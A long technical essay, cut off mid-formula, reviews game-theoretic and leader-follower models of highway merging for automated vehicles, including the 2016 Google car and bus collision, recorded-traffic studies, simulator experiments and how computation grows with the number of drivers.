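In the simulation, the aggressive and normal drivers both entered ahead of Vehicle 4, and the aggressive driver entered sooner. The cautious driver slowed down, let Vehicles 4 and 5 pass, entered behind them and then moved to the middle lane, probably because Vehicle 5 was too close.

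The second scenario removes the option of speeding up. The merging car starts 10 m further back, and Vehicle 3's nose is only 5 m, roughly one car's length, ahead of Vehicle 4's. The aggressive driver entered behind Vehicle 4, and the normal and cautious drivers entered behind Vehicle 5. All three then moved to the middle lane for more headway.

These runs provide little evidence about the game itself, because the five mainline cars hold preset speeds and never change lanes. The merging driver works out a rival's best response, but the rival will carry on regardless. A rule of merging into any large enough gap might have produced similar merges.

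### How much the merge disturbs other traffic

For a further set of simulations, Yoo and Langari gave the mainline car in the nearest lane a driver who follows their discretionary lane-change model. They measured two effects on that car while the other merged. The longitudinal disturbance is

$$D_{long}=\int \max(v_0-v,\,0)\,dt,$$

where $v_0$ is the car's original speed and $v$ is its speed during the merge. This is the distance the car loses by slowing down, so driving 5 m/s slower for four seconds costs 20 m. The lateral disturbance is the car's sideways movement from changing lanes. They call the results semi-quantitative:

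| Mainline driver | Distance lost | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cautious | Least when the merging driver is normal, much more when that driver is very cautious or very aggressive | Same pattern |
| Normal | Moderate with any merging driver | Least when the merging driver is normal, considerably more with either extreme |
| Fully aggressive | Fairly small | Can be large, but small when the merging driver is normal |

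Both aggressive and very timid merging disturb traffic. According to Yoo and Langari, a cautious mainline driver may slow down considerably to let a hesitant driver in. An aggressive mainline driver tends to go past, and the merging driver then has to find another gap.

That outcome is harmless only if another gap exists, and in dense traffic, which Yoo and Langari did not simulate, there often isn't one. They also measured only the car next to the merge, although they cite earlier findings that a small delay at one point can grow into severe congestion further back.

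### What the merging driver leaves out

The mainline driver may be playing another game at the same time, with cars in the middle lane. Yoo and Langari acknowledge that this affects what the mainline driver does about the merge. But in their model, the merging driver considers only the mainline driver's actions, not the reasons for them.

In the earlier case, a lorry close behind the mainline car made yielding worth −12 to the mainline driver instead of 1. A merging driver who overlooks the lorry goes, expecting 3, but the mainline driver holds and the merging driver gets −10.

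When a lorry is close behind the mainline driver, no single number in the table is always right for yielding, because the payoff depends on how the lorry driver reacts to the same merge. Entering −12 is wrong if the lorry driver has also seen the merging car and is already easing off. Yielding is then worth 1 to the mainline driver, and a merging driver who assumed −12 waits unnecessarily and gets 1 instead of 3.

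In Yoo and Langari's own version of the game, the mainline driver makes room by moving left, but a car coming up in the middle lane can prevent this even if the driver is willing. Modellers disagree about whether to include this response. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (2024) treats it as important enough to need its own model. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) assume that mainline drivers stay in their lane, on the grounds that drivers usually respond to a merging car by adjusting their speed. They also assume that the automated car interacts only with its neighbours in the queue, and they concede that both assumptions have limits on real multi-lane roads.

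A third driver can also make a two-driver game too pessimistic. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example at a simulated intersection where whoever arrives first goes first. The automated car arrives after Vehicle 2, so it would normally wait. But Vehicle 2 has to wait for Vehicle 3, which arrived even earlier and whose path does not cross the automated car's. The automated car can therefore go at once. A game with all three players finds this solution, whereas separate games against Vehicle 2 and Vehicle 3 result in the automated car yielding.

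The highway equivalent is a mainline car that is approaching fast but will soon have to brake for the car in front of it. A gap is about to open regardless of what the mainline driver prefers, so a merging driver who considers only those preferences may wait unnecessarily.

A common way to deal with several cars is to play a separate game with each neighbour and then take the most cautious answer. In *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023) warn that this can produce overly conservative driving and even deadlock, since each game covers only one pair. If every car in a group is automated and uses this rule, they may all give way to one another.

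### Later controllers with the same two-driver core

Engineers building automated cars kept the two-driver game and worked mostly on the parts around it. In *Addressing Mandatory Lane Change Problem with Game Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2018), up to three surrounding cars count as players, but each plays a separate two-player game with the car that needs to change lanes. "Model predictive control" means planning some seconds ahead, carrying out the first step and planning again.

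The following year, *A Game Theoretic Four-Stage Model Predictive Controller for Highway Driving* (2019) applied a similar design to highway driving more generally. The automated car chooses when to start and finish its lane change and which path to follow. The surrounding drivers choose an acceleration and a lane, and their payoffs depend on position, headway and speed. The automated car's payoff is the negative of the cost that its motion planner minimises. This improves on choosing a lane in the game and leaving a separate controller to work out how to reach it, because the payoff now reflects how difficult the manoeuvre would be. The tests used a simulated highway, first with programmed traffic and then with a human driver taking part in a mandatory lane change. The abstract reports good predictions and reasonable decisions, but gives no figures and names no baseline.

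In *A Game Theoretic Model Predictive Controller With Aggressiveness Estimation*, Zhang, Langari and colleagues (2020) compared their controller with a level-k controller, which assumes that drivers think only a fixed number of steps ahead about one another. Their controller signals a lane change, solves a separate two-player leader-follower game with each nearby candidate car, and uses the results to select one target car. It then estimates that driver's aggressiveness from the interaction and completes the lane change. They report that it did so safely with both human and simulated drivers.

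In *Lane-merging strategy for a self-driving car in dense traffic* (2021), Ji, Orsag and Han model merging as a game in which the self-driving car leads and the cars in the next lane follow. The self-driving car can keep its speed, accelerate, decelerate or merge. In the test, it starts from a standstill beside a queue of four cars, which are 10 m apart and moving at 2.5 m/s (9 km/h). Each simulated driver has a politeness value of either 0.1 or 0.9. The driver alongside is impolite in one scenario and polite in another, and in a third that driver and both of the drivers behind are impolite. The researchers compared their method with a conventional rule-based one and judged theirs closer to human decision-making. They limited the number of interacting cars to keep the computation light enough for a production vehicle.

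A follow-up short paper, Ji and Han's *Optimal Decision-Making Strategies for Self-Driving Car Inspired by Game Theory*, explains how the self-driving car estimates a rival's politeness. The car signals and then watches the rival's speed. The estimate rises if the rival slows down and falls if it accelerates or keeps its speed. In the simulated merge, Car 3 refuses to make room after 5 s, the self-driving car lets it pass, and Car 4 yields at 10 s.

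This is a sensible way to handle a driver whose motives are unknown, and it partly deals with the lorry. A mainline driver who dares not brake will keep going, the estimate will fall, and the self-driving car will correctly wait, even though the driver is not being rude. But the estimate can become outdated when circumstances change. Once the lorry drops back, the "impolite" driver may be willing to yield, but the estimate still reflects the earlier refusal. In a slow queue the opposite mistake seems more likely, because cars constantly slow down for the car in front. The self-driving car could mistake that for courtesy and start to move over just as the queue speeds up and the gap closes. Lin and Tian say that a 2021 dense-traffic method, which treats the merging car as the leader, needs reliable models of how the follower will respond.

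The most recent of these controllers, presented by Shi, Zhai and Liu (2025) in *Stackelberg Game Based on Trajectory Prediction for Lane Change in Mixed Traffic*, also forecasts the other car's path. The automated car is the leader and the human driver in the target lane is the follower in three typical scenarios. The human driver's payoff combines safety, comfort and efficiency with driving style. The automated car optimises its sequence of accelerations and the moment of the lane change together, using predictive control and a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates.

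Choosing the car's speed and the timing of its lane change together makes sense, since the best moment to move over depends on how fast the car is going by then. In simulation, the car's heading varied 60% less than under strategies without a game, and its yaw rate, the speed at which it turns, was 67.59% lower. These are large improvements in smoothness, but they don't show how well the controller predicted human drivers or how much the game contributed. The method also added a trajectory forecast and a joint optimiser, either of which could make a lane change smoother. A more informative baseline would keep both and replace the follower with a car that ignores the leader.

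Other recent planners still consider neighbours separately. The planner in *Dynamic Game-Informed Lane Changing*, for instance, builds a separate game tree for each relevant surrounding car. In *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, by contrast, Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2025) treat merging as a choice among gaps and plan the paths of several cars together.

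### When the nearest rival is enough

The best argument for two-driver games is that a merging car can collide only with cars whose paths cross its own. Liu, Wan and colleagues use this to prove that an automated car at an intersection stays safe even if it leaves more distant cars out of the game, though it becomes less efficient because it sometimes waits when it could have gone. They add that human drivers behave in much the same way, watching the cars they might hit and, if they can, the cars that influence those.

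The proof assumes that the payoffs already make the game's solution safe for the players included. The lorry undermines that assumption. The merging car's path crosses only the mainline car's, but a game between those two drivers predicts that the mainline driver will yield even though the lorry makes yielding unsafe. Liu, Wan and colleagues also include a final check that makes the car yield if the chosen action looks unsafe. Yielding is nearly always possible at a stop line, but on an acceleration lane it is possible only until the lane ends, and a car that has stopped there has to enter fast traffic from a standstill. Needless waiting, which only causes delay at an intersection, can therefore become dangerous on a ramp.

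Evidence also suggests that a few players are usually enough, provided they are the right ones. Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025), in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, trained a neural network to pick out the influential players from everyone's past movements. It typically cut the size of the game by 50% to 75%, and performance stayed strong relative to the full game. They warn that picking a fixed number of players, such as the nearest ones, can leave out someone critical. They tested the network on simulated agents and recorded pedestrians, so the percentages may not carry over to highways. Yao and Jin (2025), in *A Personalized Lane-Changing Decision System Based on Improved Stackelberg Game*, warn that including unrelated cars can make a lane-changing game fail, and they decide who the players are partway through the game.

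In light traffic, it is probably enough to model only the nearest rival. A mainline driver with open road behind and an empty lane alongside is free to respond to the merging car, and Yoo and Langari simulated roughly those conditions. In dense traffic, nearly every driver has someone close in front and close behind, so the two-driver game is least reliable there, where merging is also hardest. The intersection example proves that a third driver can change which decision is right, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and how often it matters on real highways is an open question.

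A planner can avoid some of these errors without adding a player. If the merging car's sensors detect the lorry, the planner can use the lorry's distance to limit how hard it expects the mainline car to brake. If they detect a slow car ahead of the mainline car, the planner can lower the speed it predicts for the mainline car. Both adjustments treat the third vehicle's movement as fixed, which is often reasonable for the second or two in which a gap opens or closes. They fail when the third driver also responds to the merge, as the lorry driver may, and the planner then has to include that driver in the game.

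## Who leads, and whether real drivers keep to the roles

Yoo and Langari make the driver who wants to change lanes the leader, while most later controllers make the automated car the leader. Zhang and colleagues, who model merging as a choice among gaps, note that the rationale for such assignments is not always clear and that the roles can be hard to determine in practice. The choice needs a rationale because the order of play alone determines who gets the gap in the two-driver merge.

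### Starting the manoeuvre, having right of way and being ahead

In everyday language, a driver can lead by starting the manoeuvre, by having right of way or by being ahead on the road. These may be different drivers on an acceleration lane, where the merging driver starts the manoeuvre, the mainline driver normally has right of way, and either car can be ahead. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) shows a merge recorded on a German highway in which the merging car was ahead but much slower than the mainline car. The merging driver accelerated, the mainline driver braked, and the merging car went first. A model that gave the lead to the driver with right of way would have predicted this merge incorrectly.

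Starting a manoeuvre, having right of way or being ahead does not guarantee the visible commitment that makes a driver the leader in a Stackelberg game. A merging driver can start the manoeuvre and then hang back. A mainline driver with right of way may prefer braking to insisting on it. The driver behind can easily see the car ahead, but that car may be about to stop.

Each of these is still a clue to who will yield. Two drivers come into conflict when they rely on different clues and each concludes that the other will yield.

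### When both drivers lead, or neither does

In the payoff table for the merge, if both drivers expect to lead, each gets −10 instead of the expected 3, a loss of 13 points. If both expect to follow, the merging driver waits, the mainline driver yields, and each gets 0 instead of the expected 1, a loss of only 1 point. On a real ramp, having both drivers follow is worse than it is in the table, because they still have to sort out the merge and have less road left to do it.

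Suppose the merging driver thinks there is a probability $p$ that the mainline driver also intends to lead, and will therefore hold. Going is worth $3(1-p)-10p=3-13p$, and waiting is worth $p$. Going is better only if $p$ is below 3/14, so with these payoffs the merging driver should be nearly 80% sure that the other driver will follow before going. Assigning the lead to the merging driver in advance, as some models do, sets $p$ to zero.

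### The Google car and the bus

A minor collision in February 2016 on El Camino Real, a city street in Mountain View, California, shows how this happens with real vehicles. The right-hand lane there is wide enough for two lines of traffic. A Google test car driving itself had signalled a right turn and moved to the right-hand side of the lane, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path and it stopped. It let some vehicles pass, then began to angle back towards the centre of the lane and touched the side of a passing bus.

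Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, gives its own account of the collision in *Scenes from the streets* (2016). The car was moving at about 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph. The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield "because we were ahead of it". The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to slow down or stop. The company supposes that the bus driver expected the car to stay put, and it accepts some responsibility for the collision.

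The accident report filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives the same speeds. According to CBS News' *DMV*, it adds that the car's left front struck the bus's right side and that nobody was hurt. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, also citing the report, says the contact came three seconds after the test driver judged that the bus would give way. Google wrote both the DMV report and the account it matches, and neither includes the bus driver's version, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be.

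At those speeds the bus covered about 20 m in three seconds and the car less than 3 m. The car was ahead when the software made its prediction, but the bus was alongside by the time they touched. A car moving at 2 mph also gives little sign that it is committed to going, so the bus driver may not have seen any first move to respond to. The case shows the danger of inferring who will yield from who is in front. It isn't evidence against leader-follower models in particular, because Google doesn't describe its software as using one.

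Afterwards Waymo changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles will yield less often. In game terms, this corrects the car's model of the other driver's payoffs. The change helps with buses, but the same mismatch could occur with a car driver who also thinks they are the leader.

### Setting the role with a switch

In most leader-follower models, the modeller fixes the roles. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, from September 2026, makes the role adjustable so that the researchers could deliberately set it wrong. They used one-tenth-scale cars on straight crossing paths at an intersection, which is simpler than a highway merge because the cars choose only their acceleration.

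Each controller predicts the next 1.5 seconds for a handful of possible accelerations and picks the one with the lowest total penalty for deviating from the desired speed, accelerating hard and getting close to the other car. A setting called `ego_is_leader` determines whether it solves the game as leader or follower. A separate controller has no leader and looks for a Nash equilibrium. The researchers tested the controllers first in a numerical simulation with perfect sensing, then in a virtual version of the cars, and then on the physical cars, where they recalculated their decisions 100 times a second.

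| Roles on the physical cars | What happened |
|---|---|
| One leader, one follower | The leader went and the follower yielded |
| Two leaders | The cars collided |
| Two followers | Both yielded |
| No leader (Nash), equal starting positions | Both yielded and stayed stopped |

The two middle rows match the merge table. The last row shows that a leader is useful for breaking ties. When identical cars started at identical distances from the intersection, the Nash controller's costs favoured neither, and both stopped indefinitely. When one car started 20 cm nearer, the same controller produced a passing order without a leader.

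The collision is more surprising, because these controllers could revise their decisions. In another test, a car with the leader setting gave way to a car that kept a constant speed whatever the other did. A likely explanation is that a leader repeatedly recalculates the other car's best response, and predicts that the other car will brake as long as it has room to. Two leaders starting from rest can both keep driving on this prediction until neither has room to brake.

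In the two-leader case, the simulated cars appear to have collided, as the physical cars did. The smallest distance between their centres was 0.023 m, compared with 1.262 m when the roles were consistent, and even one-tenth-scale cars overlap when their centres are 2.3 cm apart. The researchers nevertheless describe the simulation as safe, with one car yielding, and attribute the physical collision to errors in estimating position and speed. Unless the 0.023 m figure is a misprint, better sensors would not have prevented the collision.

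The switch also affects what happens after a driver has yielded. When the other car approached fast and then braked, the Nash and follower controllers stayed stopped, while the leader controller went. A follower that never changes role can therefore miss a gap the other car has left for it.

### Inferring the role from motion

An automated car can infer another driver's role from how the other car moves, but it can't choose that role. In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) treat each mainline driver's role as unknown and estimate it during the merge. They define a leader as a driver who intends to proceed and a follower as one who intends to yield, and they state that the leader need not be in front.

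Their game is only loosely a Stackelberg game. The follower doesn't wait to see the leader's move. Instead, the follower assumes the other driver might do anything and chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\gamma_f}\ \min_{\gamma_l}\ R_f(\gamma_l,\gamma_f),$$

where $\gamma_l$ and $\gamma_f$ are the leader's and follower's planned paths and $R_f$ is the follower's total payoff. The leader predicts this cautious choice and takes the best action against it. In the merge table, going could cost a merging follower 10 points and waiting can't cost anything, so the follower waits. A mainline follower yields for the same reason. The roles therefore produce the familiar outcomes even if neither driver has seen the other move, which avoids the problem of a follower who hasn't looked.

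The planner starts with a probability of 0.5 that each mainline driver is a leader. At each step, it predicts where that car would be if its driver were a leader and where it would be if its driver were a follower. It then compares both predictions with the car's actual motion. If $p_{t-1}$ is the previous probability that the driver is a leader, the new one is

$$p_t=\frac{\Lambda_{L}\,p_{t-1}}{\Lambda_{L}\,p_{t-1}+\Lambda_{F}\,(1-p_{t-1})}.$$

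$\Lambda_L$ and $\Lambda_F$ measure how well the observed motion fits the leader and follower predictions, allowing for normally distributed errors.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a leader would now be doing 25 m/s and a follower 24 m/s, that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and that the car is doing 24.2 m/s. A follower is about 3.3 times as likely as a leader to produce this observation, so the probability that the car is a leader falls from 50% to 23%. A second observation that fits equally well lowers it to 8%. With the payoffs in the merge table, the merging driver should go only if this probability is below 21%, and so should wait after the first observation and go after the second. Liu and colleagues add a safety rule, which in their tests allows at most a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome. It would give the same answer here.

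A driver's role doesn't determine who goes first. Near the end of its lane, a merging car may move in front of a driver who meant to proceed, because staying in the lane has become worse than merging. That driver can predict the move and slow down to avoid a collision. Liu and colleagues also tested the planner against simulated cars that simply followed the vehicle ahead. When these cars kept a gap of 1.5 seconds, the planner classified one as a probable follower and merged in front of it, although the car was not designed to yield. The classification was wrong but still useful, because there was enough room to merge.

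They then tested the planner on 198 merges recorded on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles as morning congestion built up. The planner controlled the merging car and completed 193 merges, ran out of lane four times and collided once. In one case it first tried to get ahead of a truck, then estimated that the truck was unlikely to yield and merged behind it, as the human driver had done.

The other cars in this test replayed their recorded movements and could not respond to the planner. This made the task harder in one way, because no driver would brake if the planner made a mistake. But the recorded drivers had been responding to a human merging at the same place, so any gap a mainline driver had made for that human also opened for the planner. The 97.5% success rate shows that the planner can find a gap in real traffic, but it is much weaker evidence that the planner could get a driver to open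 one.

Liu and colleagues also assume that each driver keeps the same role throughout the merge. The planner's estimate of that role can still change as evidence accumulates, but the more strongly it favors one role, the more contrary evidence the planner needs to detect that the driver has switched.

### Keeping several answers open

Zhang and colleagues drop the requirement that everyone plays the same kind of game. They note that a car can switch between leading and following. Their planner considers three possible solutions to the merge: the Nash equilibrium, the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the automated car leads, and the one in which it follows. The automated car chooses a gap and decides whether to keep its lane, change lanes, or probe by moving partway towards the next lane. The mainline driver either asserts or yields.

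A second program, the branch model predictive controller, turns these solutions into a tree-shaped path. The shared first part has to be safe whichever way the other driver behaves. The path then splits into one branch for each equilibrium, and each branch has to be safe only for that equilibrium. The car drives the beginning of the shared part and then plans again, ten times a second.

The merge table gives a rough value for delaying to learn the mainline driver's role. If that driver is equally likely to lead or follow, going at once averages −3.5 points and waiting averages 0.5. A merging driver who could learn the role first would go against a follower and wait for a leader, averaging 2. Learning the role is therefore worth up to 1.5 points, less the value of the time and road it uses. Probing is a way to get that information, and the planner's objective includes a term that rewards it.

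The tree slightly understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the other driver's behaviour is known for certain once the branches separate and doesn't change afterwards. Frequent replanning limits the effect of an error in either assumption, but if the other driver has given no clear sign by the branching point, the car still faces the same uncertainty and has less space.

Zhang and colleagues tested the branching planner in 100 four-second merging scenarios from recorded traffic. When the other cars replayed their recordings, it had no collisions. A planner that considered only Stackelberg equilibria had one, and so did a planner that assumed the other driver always yields. When the other cars could react, none of the three collided. A difference of one collision in 100 is too small to rank the methods, and a planner that used only the Nash equilibrium had no collisions either. The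 branching planner usually kept a larger safety margin than the Nash planner. It moved towards the new lane slightly more slowly than the Stackelberg planner because it often began by probing.

In one scenario, a mainline driver slowed for the first second, as if to yield, and then sped up. The planner that assumed the driver would yield reacted too late, and the cars collided. With the branching planner, the merging car returned to its original lane, and the two cars were always at least 4.1 seconds from a collision at their current speeds and headings, compared with 2.5 seconds for the Nash planner. A fixed role cannot represent a driver who changes roles in mid-merge, so it matters how often real drivers do this.

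### The order of speed changes in recorded traffic

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for leaders and followers in recordings of real traffic. They extracted 11,879 interactions between pairs of vehicles from six datasets covering highways, city streets, intersections and roundabouts. Just over half involved one car following another, 3,296 were merges, and the rest involved cars on crossing or converging paths. They kept only interactions in which at least one car's speed differed markedly from its normal speed.

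For each car, they calculated a reference speed from the road layout, allowing for bends and stop lines. A change of behaviour begins when the car's speed differs from this reference by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 400 ms. If both cars change behaviour, the interaction is concurrent when the changes begin within 400 ms of each other and sequential otherwise. If only one car changes behaviour, the interaction is one-sided.

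Across the datasets and types of interaction, 34% to 59% were concurrent and 34% to 55% were sequential. At most 13% were one-sided. Among the sequential interactions, the order was stable in 80% to 100%. These are the figures for merges:

| Dataset | Merges | Concurrent | Sequential | Stable order, as a share of sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION (mixed roads) | 225 | 59% | 37% | 87% |
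| highD (German highways) | 63 | 44% | 48% | 97% |
| inD (German intersections) | 92 | 54% | 45% | 81% |
| rounD (German roundabouts) | 258 | 51% | 45% | 96% |
| Waymo (mostly city streets) | 1,996 | 52% | 41% | 81% |
| nuPlan (city streets) | 662 | 58% | 34% | 92% |

Li and colleagues conclude that no single game describes all interactions. They take concurrent interactions as support for models with simultaneous moves, and sequential interactions with a stable order as support for leader-follower models. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of merges with the pattern a leader-follower model predicts, which is 31% to 46% depending on the dataset. If timing is the right test, a planner that always assumes a leader and a follower uses the wrong game for most merges.

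The highway figures are the most relevant here but the least certain, because they come from only 63 highD merges. Of these, 28 were concurrent, 30 sequential and 5 one-sided, and 29 of the 30 sequential merges had a stable order. The true share of sequential merges could easily be anywhere from 35% to 60%, and the data can't show whether highway merges are more orderly than merges in town.

It is also doubtful that "stable" means drivers kept to their roles. Li and colleagues call an order stable if it reverses at most once. The interactions are also brief, with median lengths of 2.2 to 3.5 seconds across the datasets. If each driver changes speed only once in that time, the order can't reverse twice. A high rate of stability is therefore close to what one would expect from drivers who had little time to act.

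The timing test has a bigger problem with merges. It uses only speed, but the first visible move in a merge is often a turn signal or a drift towards the line. If a merging driver moves over at constant speed and the mainline driver brakes, the test records only the mainline driver's change and counts the interaction as one-sided, even though the merging driver clearly led and the mainline driver followed.

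Even an accurate record of which car moved first doesn't show which driver is the leader in the game. A mainline driver who sees a car coming down the ramp may brake early to make room, before the merging driver has done anything. The mainline driver moves first but is still the follower, because they are responding to a move they expect. Li and colleagues count how often one car changed speed first, but they don't report whether it was the merging car or the mainline car, so their results neither support nor contradict Yoo and Langari's choice of leader.

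They also checked whether the second car responded to the first. Averaged over the datasets, it did in about 41% of the pairs they could assess. In the other 59%, the second car had begun to change before the first car did. They left out cars that showed no response within two seconds, so the share of all first moves that drew a response would be lower than 41%.

About 64% of the responses came within 400 ms, which is very fast for a driver who has to notice a change of speed and move a foot to the pedal. Some of these drivers were probably anticipating the other car, and others may have been reacting to the same thing as the other car, such as a queue ahead. Li and colleagues warn that their evidence concerns the timing of visible behaviour and doesn't establish how drivers decide. I think the study is good evidence that visible changes in speed often come close together, but weak evidence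 about which game, if any, the drivers are playing.

### Merging as the work of both drivers

In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) ran a controlled experiment with nine pairs of people at Delft University of Technology, who drove towards a point where two lanes became one. Each participant saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only the accelerator and brake. The layout was symmetrical, and the researchers told participants that neither car had right of way. They asked participants to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. A collision led to a 20-second delay.

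Each run began in a tunnel, where the participants could watch both cars but not control them. They gained control once both cars had left the tunnel, at which point the cars were always on a collision course. The researchers varied the difference in speed and the projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither driver did anything. Each pair drove eleven combinations ten times each, for 110 merges per pair and 990 in all, of which 28 ended in a collision.

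Starting positions and speeds determined most of the outcomes. When the cars started with no difference between them, each went first about half the time. In five of the ten other combinations, the same car went first in every run that didn't end in a collision, whoever was driving. In a sixth, the same car went first in all but one of these runs, and in the remaining four it did so in a large majority. According to the researchers' statistical model, each extra metre of projected headway roughly tripled the odds of going first. A higher speed lowered the odds, because the faster car was usually further back when the drivers took control.

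Being ahead therefore predicts who goes first, but it doesn't define the leader. The Google car's prediction about the bus was based on a reasonable clue, but it was too confident, and the vehicles were very unequal.

The participants also didn't wait for one another. In most runs, one driver accelerated and the other braked as soon as they gained control. Siebinga and colleagues infer that, by watching the cars in the tunnel, the two had already formed compatible ideas about who would go first. In the merge table, this amounts to choosing between go/yield and wait/hold without either driver moving first. The cars' positions select the outcome, as the order of play does in a Stackelberg model.

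The drivers got off the collision course faster when the situation was clearer. The researchers estimate from their model that this took about 1.6 seconds when the cars had equal speeds and positions, and about 0.6 seconds when the speeds were equal but the driver who went first had a 4 m advantage. Drivers also tended to hold a steady acceleration until something prompted them to change it. The researchers take this as evidence that people look for a plan that is good enough and revise it when it stops working, instead of continuously calculating the best action.

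In the simulator, much of the difference between slowing down and passing came from where the cars started. Researchers studying recorded merges might therefore mistake the effect of starting position for courtesy or rudeness. A planner that estimates a driver's role or politeness should first account for what almost any driver would have done from the same position.

Siebinga and colleagues (2024) modeled both drivers together, with no leader. Each simulated driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be, based on how that car has been moving. The driver uses both to estimate the risk of a collision. If the risk exceeds a personal threshold, the driver changes the plan, and if it stays low for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving. The model adjusts the thresholds to account for the driver behind having a greater incentive to act.

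In one pair, the driver on the left did nearly all the work of avoiding collisions, while the driver on the right hardly changed speed. The model reproduces this by giving the right-hand driver a higher tolerance for risk. That driver's apparent leadership results from the interaction between two people with different risk thresholds, so the same person might yield more with a bolder partner.

The model also reproduces misunderstandings between drivers. In some simulated runs, one driver accelerated and then switched to braking just as the other began braking in response to the acceleration. Both were then yielding, and one car came to a complete stop. Human pairs had similar misunderstandings, but theirs ended in a smaller change of speed or a collision, never a standstill. Two drivers who both try to follow may therefore be in more danger than the 0, 0 in the merge table suggests, if each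 is responding to what the other was doing a moment ago.

In 990 simulated merges, the model produced 29 collisions and an average gap of 4.8 m, compared with 28 collisions and 4.5 m for the human drivers. This match is limited evidence for the model, because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same drivers and chose ten other parameters by hand. Speed also had less effect on who went first in the model than among the human drivers. Still, the simulations show that a model can produce stable, unequal roles without anyone assigning them.

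Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, argues that game theory suits merging poorly because it was originally developed for single decisions and assumes rational players who don't communicate. This criticism fits Kita's model and Yoo and Langari's, but it applies less to planners that infer roles or probe for them, since they treat the other car's movements as information about its driver's intentions. The experiment also partly supports the simpler models, as Siebinga and colleagues note that the strong effect of starting positions agrees with Kita's model.

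The simulator left out much of what makes the role uncertain on a highway. Participants could not steer, neither car had right of way, and the view from above made speeds easier to judge. Each participant also met the same opponent 110 times, enough to learn that person's habits, whereas drivers on a ramp usually meet once. But the results suggest a way to improve role inference. Liu and colleagues' planner begins each merge with even odds that the other driver will yield. In the simulator, a car with a 4 m advantage at equal speed went first about 99% of the time, so a planner could base its initial odds on the cars' positions and speeds, then update them as the other driver moves. The planner would need highway data to set those odds, because a mainline driver with right of way may not give up the gap as readily as the participants did.

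## How the computation grows with the number of drivers

Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, object that going beyond three players "complicates computing a Stackelberg solution", especially when the drivers make many moves. Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, write that the computations become "quite complex" with more than two drivers. They make this criticism of a model with several moves, and they criticize a one-move highway model only for being limited to one move.

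The two judgements are not independent, because Yildiray Yildiz co-wrote both papers. Both papers also introduce a rival method without a leader, which Li and colleagues ran with up to 30 vehicles. Neither passage gives a running time or a proof, so "complicates" could mean anything from slower computation to infeasible computation.

The objection has support from researchers who favour leader-follower games. *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) states that existing methods often fail to scale and can handle at most two or three levels of decisions. It too introduces a new method, but one that keeps the leader.

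### One choice from a short list

In Yoo and Langari's model, each driver has three actions, so $N$ drivers have $3^N$ possible outcomes. A program that works back from the last driver has to look at each outcome once. Li and colleagues give their simulated drivers seven actions: keep going, accelerate or brake (each gently or hard), and change lanes left or right.

| Drivers | Outcomes with 3 actions each | Outcomes with 7 actions each |
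|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 49 |
| 3 | 27 | 343 |
| 5 | 243 | 16,807 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 282,475,249 |

Suppose a program evaluates a million outcomes per second, which is slow for a modern computer. Evaluating every outcome for three drivers takes less than a millisecond, whether each driver has three actions or seven. For ten drivers, it takes about 0.06 seconds with three actions each, but nearly five minutes with seven. Within a tenth of a second, a planner could handle ten drivers with three actions each or five drivers with seven.

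The computation grows exponentially with the number of drivers, and a game with twenty drivers and three actions each would take about an hour to solve. But the computation doesn't jump suddenly at the third or fourth driver, and few lane changes involve as many as ten. Exponential growth is therefore not a valid objection to these models when each driver chooses a single move from a short list.

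Even $3^N$ overstates the work if some drivers don't affect one another. If a leader has nine followers who respond to the leader but not to each other, the program can find each follower's best response separately. This means calculating 3 × 9 × 3 = 81 payoffs instead of checking 59,049 outcomes.

*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) treats a harder version of this case, in which the leader may randomise and knows only how likely each type of follower is. With $n$ followers, $K$ types, $A$ actions per follower and $L$ actions for the leader, the number of cases to examine is at most on the order of $n^LK^LA^{2L}$. A leader who chooses between going and waiting has $L=2$, so doubling the number of followers multiplies this bound by four, whereas doubling the number of drivers in the general game squares the count.

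Real mainline drivers respond to one another, as in the example of the lorry behind the mainline car, so the number for an actual merge falls between 81 and 59,049. Controllers that split the traffic into pairs are designed as if the number were close to 81.

### Choosing a speed instead of a lane

A real driver picks an acceleration from a continuous range. There is then no list of outcomes to go through, and finding the follower's best response to each possible action by the leader becomes an optimisation problem in itself. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two drivers' choices and $J_1$ and $J_2$ are costs that they want to keep small, the leader has to solve

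$$\min_{u_1}\ J_1\big(u_1,u_2^*(u_1)\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad u_2^*(u_1)=\arg\min_{u_2}J_2(u_1,u_2).$$

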